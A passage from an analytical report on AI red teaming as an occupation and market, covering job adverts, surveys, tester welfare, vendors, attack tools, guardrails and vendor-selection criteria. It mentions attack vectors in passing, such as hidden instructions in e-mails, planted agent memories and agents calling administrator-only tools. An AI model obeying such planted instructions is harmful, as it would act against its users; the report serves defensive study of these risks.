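The two testers who described pressure to let the blue team win worked in China for outside firms, so separation did not protect them. The pressure came from bosses and clients who did not want bad news. The university researcher worried instead that attackers would learn too much about the defence. An organisation can deal with that by keeping the teams apart until the attack is over, as European banks do, and then having them work on the repair together. Pressure from above needs a different remedy, such as having the red team report to someone who will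 not suffer if the product is late. Microsoft's central red team, which tests other departments' products, has some of this protection.

The defenders might tell these stories differently. The seventeen senior engineers in the Chinese government project might have said that the junior testers' attacks were unrealistic, or that nobody had given them time to make repairs. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with defenders who work in security operations centres, watching company networks for attacks. But the interviews covered how they use language models in their work and what could go wrong, not how they deal with findings from an AI red team.

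Some researchers propose a third arrangement, called violet teaming. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as combining the red team's search for risks with the blue team's search for solutions, which sounds much like purple teaming. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for a team that also considers how people and institutions will use a technology and what laws and budgets allow. A violet team can do this before the technology exists, whereas red and blue teams usually test something already built.

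Batalis and colleagues tried this at a pilot workshop, which they described in November 2026. It concerned AI for biosurveillance, meaning the monitoring of people and the environment for germs. They formed groups of four or five, and tried to include in each a biosurveillance researcher, a technical expert, someone with experience of government programmes and a security specialist. In three sessions with about an hour of discussion each, every group followed one imaginary AI capability:

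- In the first session, the group advised the US defence department on which capability would be most useful.
- In the second, it played a well-funded group of attackers deciding whether that capability would help them.
- In the third, it played government managers who had to put the capability into use and deal with the weaknesses.

Playing the attackers changed the groups' view of the danger. Public debate had focused on AI helping someone design a more harmful germ, but the groups found that these particular capabilities would only make such a plan more complicated. They worried more about attackers feeding the system false data, which could set off false alarms and destroy trust in it. Not all the remedies were technical. One group proposed phoning the laboratory to guard against a falsified result. In another case, the policy experts pointed out that a promising idea needed legal powers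 the agency in the scenario lacked.

Batalis and colleagues told workshop participants at the start that they would have a chance to solve the problems they found, and believed that this made it easier to discuss weaknesses openly. In the Chinese interviews, weaknesses usually came to light when little time was left to deal with them. The workshop is weak evidence that violet teaming works better, because the organisers judged their own event, no other group tried the same task in a different format, and nobody had to repair a real system. Violet teaming looks more useful for deciding what to build than for getting a red team's findings fixed.

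### Strain and contract work

Red-teaming an AI model can be distressing, which attacking a network usually isn't. To find out whether a model will help a racist or an abuser, the tester may have to write in that person's voice, read and record the answer, and then do it again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that this is harder on people than content moderation, because the tester helps to create the material. They cite earlier interviews in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts.

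Part of the argument is an analogy with an experiment in which volunteers showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual student, although they knew she wasn't real. However, people who took part in an Anthropic red-teaming study felt positively about the tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects. It discusses simple measures such as warnings, breaks, and letting testers refuse or choose topics.

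Most of the Chinese participants' companies offered no formal psychological support, and one outsourced tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. At the e-commerce platform, the team that tested for AI-generated pornography was at first mostly men. Some complained of the effects and moved to other work or left. The managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to resign, and gradually gave the job to them. According to the woman who described this, every new female red-teamer was now sent to that work. No official role list has a rule for who should do it.

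Many red-teamers are not regular employees, which affects their welfare and their findings. Pendse and colleagues point out that people without employment benefits may find it hard to get mental health care. An academic whom Singh and colleagues interviewed was happy to test models under contract because it improved her own expertise, but she had a salary from elsewhere, while people who live on such work have only temporary jobs without benefits. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for a fee, have a reason to hurry. In one Anthropic study, some wrote a template for an insult and kept swapping words in it, without much thought about whether the attacks were useful.

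A governance expert in the same interviews complained that large developers hire red-teamers through other firms, and asked why anyone should trust results from people with no training in testing. Doctors and other specialists would reply that they can recognise dangerous answers that a security tester would miss. There was no agreed qualification for either kind of tester.

Secrecy agreements can stop a finding from reaching the developer. Contracted red-teamers told Singh and colleagues that they often decided not to discuss a safety problem with the company that hired them, because the agreement might then prevent them from speaking or writing about it in public. Another interviewee, an academic who studies AI policy, suggested paying red-teamers from public funds and charitable foundations so that they would not depend on the developers whose models they test.

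## What surveys and job adverts count

Surveys and job adverts provide numbers that interviews can't. Most of the organisations that publish these numbers also sell training, certificates, software or audits in the same field, and a small difference in wording can change what a number means.

### Ten roles, four titles

For the latest edition of its guide to AI security careers, the SANS Institute, an American company that trains and certifies security staff, screened 10,643 job postings in September 2026 and sorted the work into ten roles (SANS, 2026). Employers advertise four of them under their own title: AI/ML (machine learning) security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI governance and security risk lead, and AI security architect. Five are existing security jobs to which employers have added AI duties. The tenth is real work that no employer has given a title yet.

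The 10,643 postings are the ones SANS searched for AI security jobs. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, puts the openings in SANS's job tracker in the hundreds. In March, Rob Lee, SANS's head of research, had reported more than 2,500 open postings for AI/ML security engineers alone, according to SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). The gap probably comes from how the jobs were counted, not from a collapse in demand over six months. Lee's number came from job platforms, where a search can return loosely related adverts and list the same job several times. For the guide, SANS read the open posting of each employer it names.

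None of the four titles belongs to a dedicated blue team. Engineers and architects may build protections, but neither title describes someone who watches an AI system for attacks and responds to them. SANS thinks most AI security work resembles what security analysts, incident responders and penetration testers already do, and analysts and incident responders are blue team staff. Employers can therefore advertise a specific job title for attacking AI systems, but they mostly add the work of defending them to existing jobs. SANS looked only for security jobs, so it may have missed evaluation staff whom developers hire as researchers.

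Even a job with its own title may combine several functions. An advert for an *AI Security Engineer* on the job board isecjobs lists 14 tasks. The engineer leads red team exercises and the repairs that follow, builds guardrails, develops monitoring, leads the response to incidents, and works with legal and compliance staff. At the retailer with the refund assistant, this person would have sent the hostile e-mail about the kettle, built the filter and answered the alert, and nobody else might have attacked the filter.

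A second *AI Security Engineer* advert on the same board has almost the same 14 tasks in the same order. If one employer posted both, a count of adverts by title would include that job twice. If two employers posted them, they may have copied from each other or from a template, so the similarity would be weak evidence of how either one divides the work.

### What "AI skills" means in an advert

The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies including Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, counts skills as well as job titles. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) gives its results for the G7 countries. Between October 2025 and March 2026, an average of 28.5% of cybersecurity adverts required AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Indeed calculated these figures by searching the adverts for keywords.

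Network World opened its article on the same report with the claim that 78% of cybersecurity jobs now require AI skills, and gave the 28.5% figure further down without explaining the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because the consortium explains how it was counted and over what period.

Neither figure measures the share of jobs that involve protecting AI. The adverts' recurring skills include Python programming and prompt writing as well as AI security, so the figures may include analysts who use AI to sort alerts as well as engineers who secure chatbots. In its 2025 survey of security staff, ISC2 separated using AI from protecting it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 42% of respondents named using AI to detect and respond to threats as an important AI skill, 35% named defending AI models from attack, and 30% named governance and policy.

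Employers asked for AI red teaming in 27% of the adverts that the consortium had tagged as involving AI agents, for securing AI models in 42%, and for model governance and evaluation in 24%. These percentages cover only the tagged adverts, not all cybersecurity jobs, and nobody can work out how many jobs the 27% represents without knowing how many adverts were tagged. One advert can also require all three skills. The figures are better evidence that employers want people who can attack AI than that they want separate teams to do it.

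The consortium's profile of the security operations centre (SOC) analyst lists 13 new skills, including recognising and responding to prompt injection, supervising AI agents and checking their output. SOC analysts account for 12% of cybersecurity adverts in the G7, so many blue team workers may be learning to defend AI systems without a change of title.

The consortium also describes an emerging "AI forensics expert", who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm, using evidence such as training data and records of prompts. This role is closer to a dedicated defender of AI than any of the four titles in SANS's guide. But the profile comes from only 197 adverts over 12 months, all for forensics jobs that asked for AI skills, and some may have been for ordinary investigators who use AI.

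The number of adverts can also differ from the number of people doing the work. An advertised job may stay empty, and a company may move a penetration tester into AI work without advertising the post.

### Roles that companies say they have added

SANS also surveyed 947 people for *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026). Of these, 72% were security leaders or managers, 16% worked in human resources or training, and 12% did both. More than half were in North America. The headline result is that 74% of security teams are changing their size and role structures because of AI.

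The 74% in this headline comes from a chart of AI's impact on team size, in which 31% of respondents reported a slight impact, 24% moderate, 15% significant and 4% extreme. Only 43% reported more than a slight impact. SANS notes that it measured the size of the impact, not its direction, so teams that grew are counted with teams that shrank.

SANS's finding about shrinking jobs has a similar problem. SANS writes that SOC and security analysts "lead reductions" at 32%, with red-teamers and penetration testers at 15%, but the chart's title refers to roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks. If the title is right, the figures show that AI is changing analysts' work more than testers' work, but they don't show that companies are cutting analysts' jobs.

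SANS then asked which AI-related roles organisations had newly created or filled. The most common were AI/ML security specialist (34%), AI security engineer (32%) and AI governance analyst (30%). AI test and evaluation specialists were at 25% and AI red team specialists at 23%. SANS describes these as shares of the organisations that were adding roles, but 28% of the answers were "none", so the group seems to include organisations that had added nothing.

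If the percentages apply to everyone who answered, nearly a quarter of these organisations have an AI red team specialist. That is surprisingly many, because 42% of respondents worked with security teams of ten people or fewer. Some managers may have ticked the box for a colleague who tests a chatbot a few days a year. Respondents also had to choose from SANS's list of titles, several of which closely resemble the AI roles in the US defence department's framework. They may have picked the closest match rather than a title their company uses.

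The survey has better evidence of a shared role list for ordinary cybersecurity, where the share of organisations using NICE or its European counterpart to describe security jobs rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. But neither framework has a work role for AI security.

SANS's lists of AI jobs have changed quickly. In July 2025, it published ten roles it had collected from conference talks, discussions with experts and its work on courses. The table compares the titles relevant to the four functions with those in the 2026 survey and those employers were advertising in September 2026.

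| Function | SANS's list, July 2025 | Choices in SANS's 2026 survey | Advertised under their own title, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems | AI Prompt Engineer (Security), as part of the job | AI Red Team Specialist | AI Red Team Engineer |
| Building protections | AI/ML Security Engineer | AI/ML Security Specialist, AI Security Engineer | AI/ML Security Engineer, AI Security Architect |
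| Watching for attacks and responding | AI SOC Orchestrator, AI Incident Response Orchestrator | None | None |
| Measuring behaviour | None | AI Test & Evaluation Specialist | None |
| Governance | AI Governance Lead, AI Ethics & Compliance Officer | AI Governance Analyst, AI Ethics Specialist | AI Governance and Security Risk Lead |

The two "orchestrators" of 2025 would have used AI agents to defend company networks, and defending AI systems was not their main job. The AI/ML security engineer of 2025 also built defences that use AI, whereas the engineers in the isecjobs adverts protect AI systems, so similar titles can describe different work. Some of the change comes from SANS's switch from expert opinion to adverts. The switch makes the 2026 list more reliable, but it is too early to know whether its titles will last.

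SANS published another set of roles in July 2026. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* gives salaries of up to $220,000 for an AI red team specialist and $240,000 for a lead in AI governance, risk and compliance. The list again included "orchestrators", which are not among the four advertised titles in the guide published two months later.

### Red teams that use AI

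*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), on SANS's other large survey of that year, reports that 61% of practitioners use AI in red team work, up from 33% in 2025. These respondents used AI as a tool in their attacks, much like the "AI red teams" that use AI against ordinary networks, so the figure doesn't measure how many organisations attack their own AI systems. The benefits they cited most often were getting lists of repairs from their findings and simulating threats more realistically. Their biggest worry, named by 52%, was that automated attacks might damage systems in use.

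The 61% also covers only organisations that were using AI or planning to, as reported by 536 respondents who work in security or IT. Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors, according to the announcement by SANS (2026). Backslash Security, one of the sponsors, says in its *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) that it backed the survey "because its findings match what we see". That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a company that thought them mistaken would have had less reason to sponsor the survey.

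A SANS question about what security teams do to govern AI comes closer to showing how many organisations test their AI adversarially. The most common answer, at 30%, was "AI security assessments and penetration testing", followed by working with IT and data staff on secure deployment (26%), writing risk policies (19%) and monitoring for breaches (16%). The 30% could be too high, because an assessment may be a questionnaire rather than an attack. But the four shares add up to 91%, which suggests that respondents had to pick one main activity, so the figure could also be too low if teams that mostly write policy still run tests.

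Bromiley concludes that security teams are comfortable with one-off checks and weaker at continuous oversight. The data support this less well if respondents could pick only one answer, because a team that does both would be counted only under its main activity. Still, the low figure for monitoring fits the scarcity of job titles for defending AI while it runs. There is some demand for that work, since 42% of respondents said they had observed or experienced adversarial attacks on AI models.

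Testing becomes harder when another company supplies the AI. Bromiley found that 69% of organisations assess suppliers' AI risks, but 47% of the same group trust vendors to manage those risks without an audit. He infers that many assessments are just forms to fill in. Some organisations may be checking their most important suppliers and trusting the rest, which would be a reasonable use of limited staff. A deployer that trusts its vendor depends on the developer's red team and may never see its findings.

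### Who is in charge of AI risk

Surveys about who is responsible for AI give different answers depending on the respondents' profession. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written with the governance software company Credo AI, concludes that there is "no clear best practice" for organising an AI governance team. Half of the people who do this work are in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Some companies have a separate AI governance team, and others divide the work among existing departments.

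According to Treasury & Risk (2025), the IAPP asked these questions in spring 2024 and published the report in April 2025, so the answers are now more than two years old. At that time, several departments were taking on extra AI governance work. Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*, a vendor's blog post about the report, gives the shares as 57% for privacy, 55% for legal and compliance, 53% for security, 52% for IT and 44% for data governance. Larger companies can split the work into several jobs, while smaller ones look for one person who can do all of it.

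AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that in more recent IAPP research, 67% of companies said the privacy function has primary responsibility for AI governance. The SANS survey appears to contradict this, because 76% of its respondents said their security team had a governance role for AI, up from 68% in 2025.

| Who asked | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
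| IAPP, 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | The team in which AI governance staff sit | 50% in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal |
| IAPP, reported by AdExchanger | Companies | Who has primary responsibility | 67% privacy |
| Bromiley, for SANS, 2026 | 536 security and IT practitioners | Whether the security team has a role in governing AI | 76% yes |

The two newer results can both be true, because a security team can have a role in governing AI while the privacy department has primary responsibility. The respondents also differ, since a privacy association probably reaches companies with strong privacy departments and a security training company probably reaches those with strong security teams. A fair test would put the same question to lawyers, privacy staff, security staff and data scientists in the same companies.

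SANS also asked senior security leaders and practitioners, in identical wording, whether their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Half of the leaders said yes, but only 36% of the practitioners did. Bromiley takes the gap as a sign that some programmes exist mainly on paper, or that the two groups understand "formal" differently.

The gap may also be partly due to chance. Only 57 leaders took part, and fewer than 57 must have answered this question, because no whole number of people out of 57 rounds to 50%. Even if both groups had been random samples, the true gap could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 percentage points. The leaders and practitioners also did not necessarily work for the same organisations, so the leaders may have worked for better-organised companies.

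Other publishers place responsibility higher up. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, writes that AI governance is moving from data scientists to chief executives, boards and risk committees. *The State of AI Governance 2026* (Schellman, 2026) reports that companies often expect a single leader to own the governance process, the approval of AI systems and the consequences. It contrasts this with financial controls and data privacy, where IT, security, compliance and legal staff each own a part. Only 54% of the organisations it surveyed report on AI governance to their boards. If Schellman is right, many companies have decided who answers for the consequences but not who does the work. As an audit firm, though, Schellman has a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps.

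In the SANS survey, 54% of practitioners said there were no established frameworks for auditing AI, about the same as the 52% of a year earlier. In its workforce survey, SANS found that certificates were the most common way for employers to check cybersecurity skills in general, at 64%, ahead of skills tests at hiring (49%). SANS sells certificates, and its careers guide matches each of the ten AI roles to one of its own courses and certificates. Several members of the AI Workforce Consortium also offer training. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity at the NFL, the American football league, told Infosecurity Magazine that he doesn't yet require AI certificates because they are still very new. He prefers to find out in conversation whether a candidate understands where AI fails.

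## What vendors sell and what buyers use

Companies that deploy AI can buy much of this work from vendors. Vendors design products for jobs that their customers can't or don't want to do themselves, so what they sell is indirect evidence of how deployers divide the work. A vendor's web page is a fair guide to what a product is for but not to how well it works, and there are few independent counts of buyers.

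Vendors mainly sell consulting engagements, crowds of outside testers, automated attack tools, and guardrails with monitoring. The first three cover the work of a red team and some of the work of evaluation staff, while guardrails and monitoring cover much of a blue team's work. Many of these products also generate reports for governance staff, but the customer still has to decide which risks to accept.

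### Consultants and crowds

In a consulting engagement, a security firm's specialists agree the scope with the customer, attack the system for a limited time and report what they found. IBM's team of hired hackers, X-Force Red, launched such a service for AI in 2024. Thompson's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* lists four targets: the application that uses generative AI, the platform it runs on, the pipeline that staff use to build and update models, and the model itself. The testers include data scientists and specialists in cloud and application security. Thompson argues that companies neglect the platforms and training environments, which often sit next to their most valuable data.

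Some firms work directly with the customer's defenders. Trend Micro's *Red and Purple Teaming* describes a planning call about two weeks before the engagement starts, then daily calls between Trend Micro's purple team and the customer's blue team. The customer's staff also learn to use Trend Micro's security platform. Trend Micro lists generative AI application testing as a separate service, so customers who buy only that service may not get the daily calls.

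In *Securing AI agents*, the consulting firm Milliman describes how an outside company, DeepKeep, attacked an AI agent that Milliman had developed in-house. The testers got round a well-intentioned guardrail. Most of these services assume the same division of work, in which the deployer builds the agent and outsiders attack it.

Terra Security's *Red Team vs Blue Team* claims that most enterprises have no dedicated red and blue teams for ordinary security either. It says they hire outside firms to simulate attacks on them, and handle detection themselves or through a contractor. Terra gives no source for this, and it sells automated testing to such companies.

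Prices make the claim plausible. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a 2025 post by the research firm Forrester, puts the cost of AI red teaming at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. The top salary for an AI red team specialist in SANS's July 2026 figures was $220,000. A company with one AI product can therefore hire a team of consultants once a year for less than the cost of one senior employee, while a company with ten products may find its own team cheaper.

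Forrester's advice, despite the title, is about how to test rather than whom to hire. It recommends attacking prototypes before the system is finished, testing the surrounding software, which companies often leave out of tests to save money, and running each prompt many times so that the report can give a probability. Most of the practitioners in the interview studies saw the system only after developers had built it, so testing prototypes would be a change for them. SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, a column on whether to build a team or buy the service, starts with questions the deployer has to answer in either case, such as where the company will use the model, what inputs it will receive and what could go wrong for the business.

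Crowdsourced testing replaces the consulting firm's small team with a large pool of independent researchers. HackerOne, one of the companies that organise it, also runs bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the valid weaknesses they report. Sherrets, in *AI Security 101*, describes HackerOne's AI red teaming in six steps:

1. The customer and HackerOne decide which systems to test and what they want to learn.
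2. They identify likely attacks and unintended failures.
3. They write realistic scenarios, including some with ordinary users.
4. The researchers attack the system and record how it responds.
5. They report the weaknesses, ranked by priority, with recommended fixes.
6. After the repairs, they run the tests again.

Sherrets mentions new safeguards and retraining as possible repairs, but a deployer that rents its model usually can't retrain it, and may not have the right to let outsiders attack it. *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), by the security consultancy RockCyber, cites research showing that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit independent testing for the most sensitive flaws, and that researchers acting in good faith have had accounts suspended without warning.

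A crowd of researchers brings more varied ideas than a small team, but a bounty pays only for weaknesses. When nobody reports a problem in part of a system, the customer can't tell whether that part is secure or whether researchers expected to earn too little by testing it. Sherrets calls AI red teaming "not a silver bullet" and recommends it alongside other security and governance measures.

### Tools that attack

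An automated attack tool connects to a model or product, sends it many attacks, judges the responses and writes a report. Some attacks come from a stored library, and others from a language model that adapts them to the target's answers. OWASP AI Exchange notes that these tools help plan scenarios and run attacks, and often help score the risk, but each tool covers only some threats.

Three free tools come up often:

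- PyRIT, from Microsoft, automates conversations of several turns, scores the answers and keeps logs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* also found gaps. It is weaker at tracking what an agent remembers or has already done, at attacking the way several agents coordinate, and at analysing behaviour over a long period.
- garak is a scanner from NVIDIA Research that checks language models for weaknesses, according to *AI Security Tools & Resources*, an online list. It resembles the scanners that security staff run against networks to look for known holes.
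- promptfoo tests applications built on language models. Promptfoo, the company behind it, describes it as a tool for both "evaluating and red-teaming". A developer can use it to compare how well two prompts work and then to attack the better one.

Promptfoo combines two functions in one program, and its user may be a developer on neither team. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that more than 125,000 developers use it.

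OpenAI, which agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, says over 25% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, trust Promptfoo's tools. That would be more than 125 companies, but The Next Web gives the figure as "30-plus". The smaller number may cover only paying customers, and the larger one could include companies where a single engineer downloaded the program, but neither source explains how it counted.

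Commercial tools add support and reporting. Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, ranks the problems it finds by severity and links them to standard lists of risks, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026). Deployers can buy these tools, unlike OpenAI's GPT-Red.

CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* warns that the choice of tool affects who can test and which attackers they can imitate, and that an unsuitable tool can lead to false conclusions. In the refund example, the retailer could buy a tool that types thousands of hostile messages into a chat window. If the assistant refused them all, the retailer would get a clean report, but only because the tool never sent an e-mail with hidden text.

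### Guardrails and monitoring

Guardrail products work while the AI system is in use. Radware's LLM Firewall, for example, inspects each prompt before it reaches the model and blocks prompt injections and attempts to extract private data. Products for agents also check actions. Software from Fiddler, a monitoring company, traces an agent's decisions, flags made-up answers and changes in the agent's behaviour, and keeps records for auditors. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "the flight recorder for every agent", according to Otto.

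CrowdStrike's own product, Falcon Guardian, starts one step earlier by finding the agents. CrowdStrike says the sensor program it installs on customers' computers looks for AI agents, including "shadow" agents that staff use without permission. In November 2026, the company added a "kill switch" that lets a person stop any agent. Kurtz says the switch is outside the model, so an agent cannot argue with it or rewrite it.

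CrowdStrike calls this kind of product "AI detection and response" and runs it on the same platform as its other security products, so the alerts can go to the analysts who already watch a customer's network. This fits the job adverts, in which employers mostly add defending AI systems to existing security jobs. A deployer can buy a guardrail without appointing an AI blue team, though someone still has to decide how strict it should be.

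That decision is difficult without knowing how many harmless requests the guardrail blocks. In a public directory of AI security products, Fiddler advertises responses in under a tenth of a second, and Radware lists the attacks its product blocks. Neither entry gives the share of honest users the product turns away, a figure the retailer in the refund example also lacked.

### How to choose a red-teaming vendor

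In February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a buyer's guide that covers both consulting firms and automated tools. Its intended readers are chief information security officers, security architects, governance teams and purchasing managers, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. OWASP evidently expects deployers to buy red teaming and people outside the red team to choose the vendor.

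The guide divides AI systems into two classes. Simple systems include chatbots and assistants that look up company documents. For these, a vendor should be able to hold long hostile conversations, pretend to be different people, and attack through the documents as well as the chat window. Advanced systems include agents that use tools, remember earlier sessions or work with other agents. A vendor that tests only single messages would miss attacks on these systems such as planting an instruction in an agent's memory that takes effect days later, or persuading an ordinary user's agent to call a tool reserved for administrators.

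OWASP lists these warning signs of shallow testing:

- The vendor presents a stock collection of jailbreak prompts as its own work.
- It promises one-click testing or complete coverage.
- It looks only at what the model writes and ignores the actions that an agent takes.

Good signs in a vendor include attacks that the customer can repeat, tests designed for the customer's system that find something new, a report that explains the effect on the business, and a person who checks every serious finding. OWASP also wants measurements that buyers can understand, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, and how often an agent calls a tool unsafely. It warns against severity scores that the vendor can't explain.

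The governance questions are mostly about the customer's data: how long the vendor keeps prompts and answers, who can see them, and whether it passes them to another company's model. A vendor should also be able to run tests automatically whenever developers change the product and test dangerous actions in a safe copy of the system. It should keep logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step, which would help the customer's engineers make repairs. In Help Net Security's account, though, the criteria cover what the vendor delivers, while the customer decides who receives a finding and by when they must act on it.

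RockCyber addresses part of this gap. It recommends that companies decide before the test which findings would block a release, because a company that waits until afterwards will set the threshold to fit the launch date. It also recommends that a blocked release stay blocked until the testers have repeated the original attack against the repaired system. Setting the threshold in advance would give governance staff a task before the red team starts.

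The German security firm usd found the criteria useful but limited. Its testers object in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) that a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real transactions, so the two classes can mislead. They want tests of the whole product, including its website and user permissions. They also think OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence, and usd, which sells testing by human experts, benefits if buyers agree. It has no similar stake in its remark that most people in German-speaking countries would call these services penetration tests, not red teaming, so even a guide to buying red teaming doesn't settle what the term covers.

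### A map of the market

OWASP also keeps a catalogue of AI security products. Scott Clinton, the project's co-chair, told the security company ReversingLabs that the first edition listed fewer than 30 products and the update for the second quarter of 2026 listed nearly 200. That update was the first to include a separate map for red teaming, the *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026).

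OWASP's *Solutions Landscape* sorts products by function, using a taxonomy that OWASP wrote for the purpose. The taxonomy divides the capabilities teams need into red, blue and purple teaming at each stage of an AI system's life. *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (Dror, 2026), published on the website of the security vendor Lasso, gives examples. While a company prepares its data, the red team adds poisoned examples to test their effect, and the blue team checks where the data came from. During development, both teams work in a shared test environment. Once the system is running, automated attackers keep probing it while monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour.

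OWASP's taxonomy goes further towards a shared list of duties than the laws and draft standards do, because it also covers the blue team. But it lists abilities rather than jobs, so its three colours could describe three departments or three features of one software tool.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an interactive version of the catalogue. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* puts 145 products under generative AI, 84 under agents and 39 under red teaming, or 268 in all. A second count, of 238 commercial and 40 open-source products, comes to 278. Products can also appear under several stages of work:

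| Stage of work | Products listed |
|---|---|
| Test and evaluate | 110 |
| Monitor | 93 |
| Operate | 85 |
| Govern | 71 |
| Deploy | 59 |
| Develop and experiment | 55 |
| Scope and plan | 45 |
| Augment and fine-tune data | 27 |
| Release | 23 |

The product counts for the stages add up to 568, so the average product covers about two stages. At least 71 of the 110 products for testing are outside the red-teaming category, so a buyer who looks only in that category will miss most of them. The category is also loosely defined. OWASP's *Red Teaming* page includes an automated attack tool from Zenity, Fiddler's monitoring platform, and a training game in which staff practise attacks.

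The catalogue depends on submissions. In its February newsletter, OWASP (2026) invited entries for the red-teaming map by 20 March. Some listed companies, including Straiker and NeuralTrust, also sponsor the project. Clinton describes the guide as free of vendor bias, and the directory has a notice saying it is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. In *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift*, on Straiker's website, Modalavalasa (2026) attributes the company's appearance in all three 2026 maps to the way it built its product. A simpler explanation is that Straiker sells both an attack tool and a guardrail. The catalogue lists what companies offer but has no figures on how many customers use the products.

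### Attack and defence from one seller

Large companies have been buying these specialists. In March, OWASP (2026) listed five former sponsors that had been bought: SPLX by Zscaler, Pangea by CrowdStrike, CalypsoAI by F5, Lakera by Check Point, and Prompt Security by SentinelOne. All five buyers sell security products, and CrowdStrike (2025) also announced the Pangea deal itself. Companies outside the security industry have bought specialists too. OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo, and the software company Red Hat bought Chatterbox Labs, whose products test models and provide guardrails, according to Phoronix's *Red Hat Acquires Another AI Company*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported Anaconda's purchase in August.

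CrowdStrike is the clearest example of one vendor bringing together AI attack and monitoring tools. It had sold AI red teaming as a consulting service since November 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2024). In early November 2026, it agreed to buy Dreadnode for its automated attacks and Fiddler for its monitoring. The Wall Street Journal reported prices of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. Fiddler is five years older and had raised much more money, so the difference in price may not mean that customers value monitoring more than attack. CrowdStrike expects to complete both purchases by the end of January 2027.

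Such a bundle can shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* reports that Dreadnode's tests will feed policy recommendations into Falcon Guardian. If those tests show that an agent obeys hidden text in e-mails, Guardian could receive a suggested rule against it without anyone writing a report. Dror argues that separate products for testing, monitoring and enforcement don't share information, so systems stay exposed while a finding moves between them.

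Casey's *You can't firewall a conversation* describes a global bank, an F5 customer, that had more than 50 planned uses of AI but couldn't launch any because it couldn't prove to its internal auditors that they were safe. Red teaming supplied the evidence, and the bank is now using the findings to build its own security controls. In this account, the demand for red teaming came from the auditors. Casey is an F5 executive and doesn't name the bank, so outsiders can't check how much the testing improved its defences.

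A company that sells both an attack tool and a guardrail has a conflict of interest, because it tests its own defence. It has a reason to find many failures before the sale, since each one helps sell the guardrail, and few afterwards. Even an honest seller may build both products from the same list of known attacks. If that list has no e-mails with hidden text, the tool won't send one, the guardrail probably won't look for one, and the test will show no problem.

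OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a similar concern about the maker of the product. OpenAI is building Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* reports that Frontier will also help customers repair weaknesses and document their testing for regulators. A customer could get the agents, the attacks on them, the repairs and the evidence for its governance staff from one supplier. OpenAI has kept promptfoo open source, so customers can read the code, change the tests or run them against another company's model. This reduces the risk, although few buyers are likely to read the code.

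Both readings are plausible. The most helpful evidence would be a comparison of a seller's tests of a guardrail with an outsider's tests of the same guardrail, but neither side has published one. Until someone does, a deployer can get most of the benefit of each arrangement by using the bundle for daily tests and occasionally hiring a different firm to attack the guardrail. That firm should report to the risk department or the auditors, not to the team that chose the bundle.

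### Courses, certificates and accreditation

Buyers who hire an outside tester need a way to judge that person's competence. Many courses are available, but completing one is weaker evidence than passing an independent examination. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists a free beginners' course from Microsoft, a free course from Giskard with practical exercises on attacking language models, and a paid intermediate course from NVIDIA for data scientists and security staff. Microsoft and NVIDIA also publish attack tools, so their courses may spread a common way of working.

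A certificate such as those SANS sells would count as the fifth mark of a standard model only if buyers or regulators with no connection to the issuer asked for it by name. The European rules for testing banks require certifications, but the AI market works differently. Help Net Security's account of OWASP's criteria advises buyers to judge the work itself, such as repeatable attacks and new findings, and mentions no certificate. Forrester's post doesn't recommend one either.

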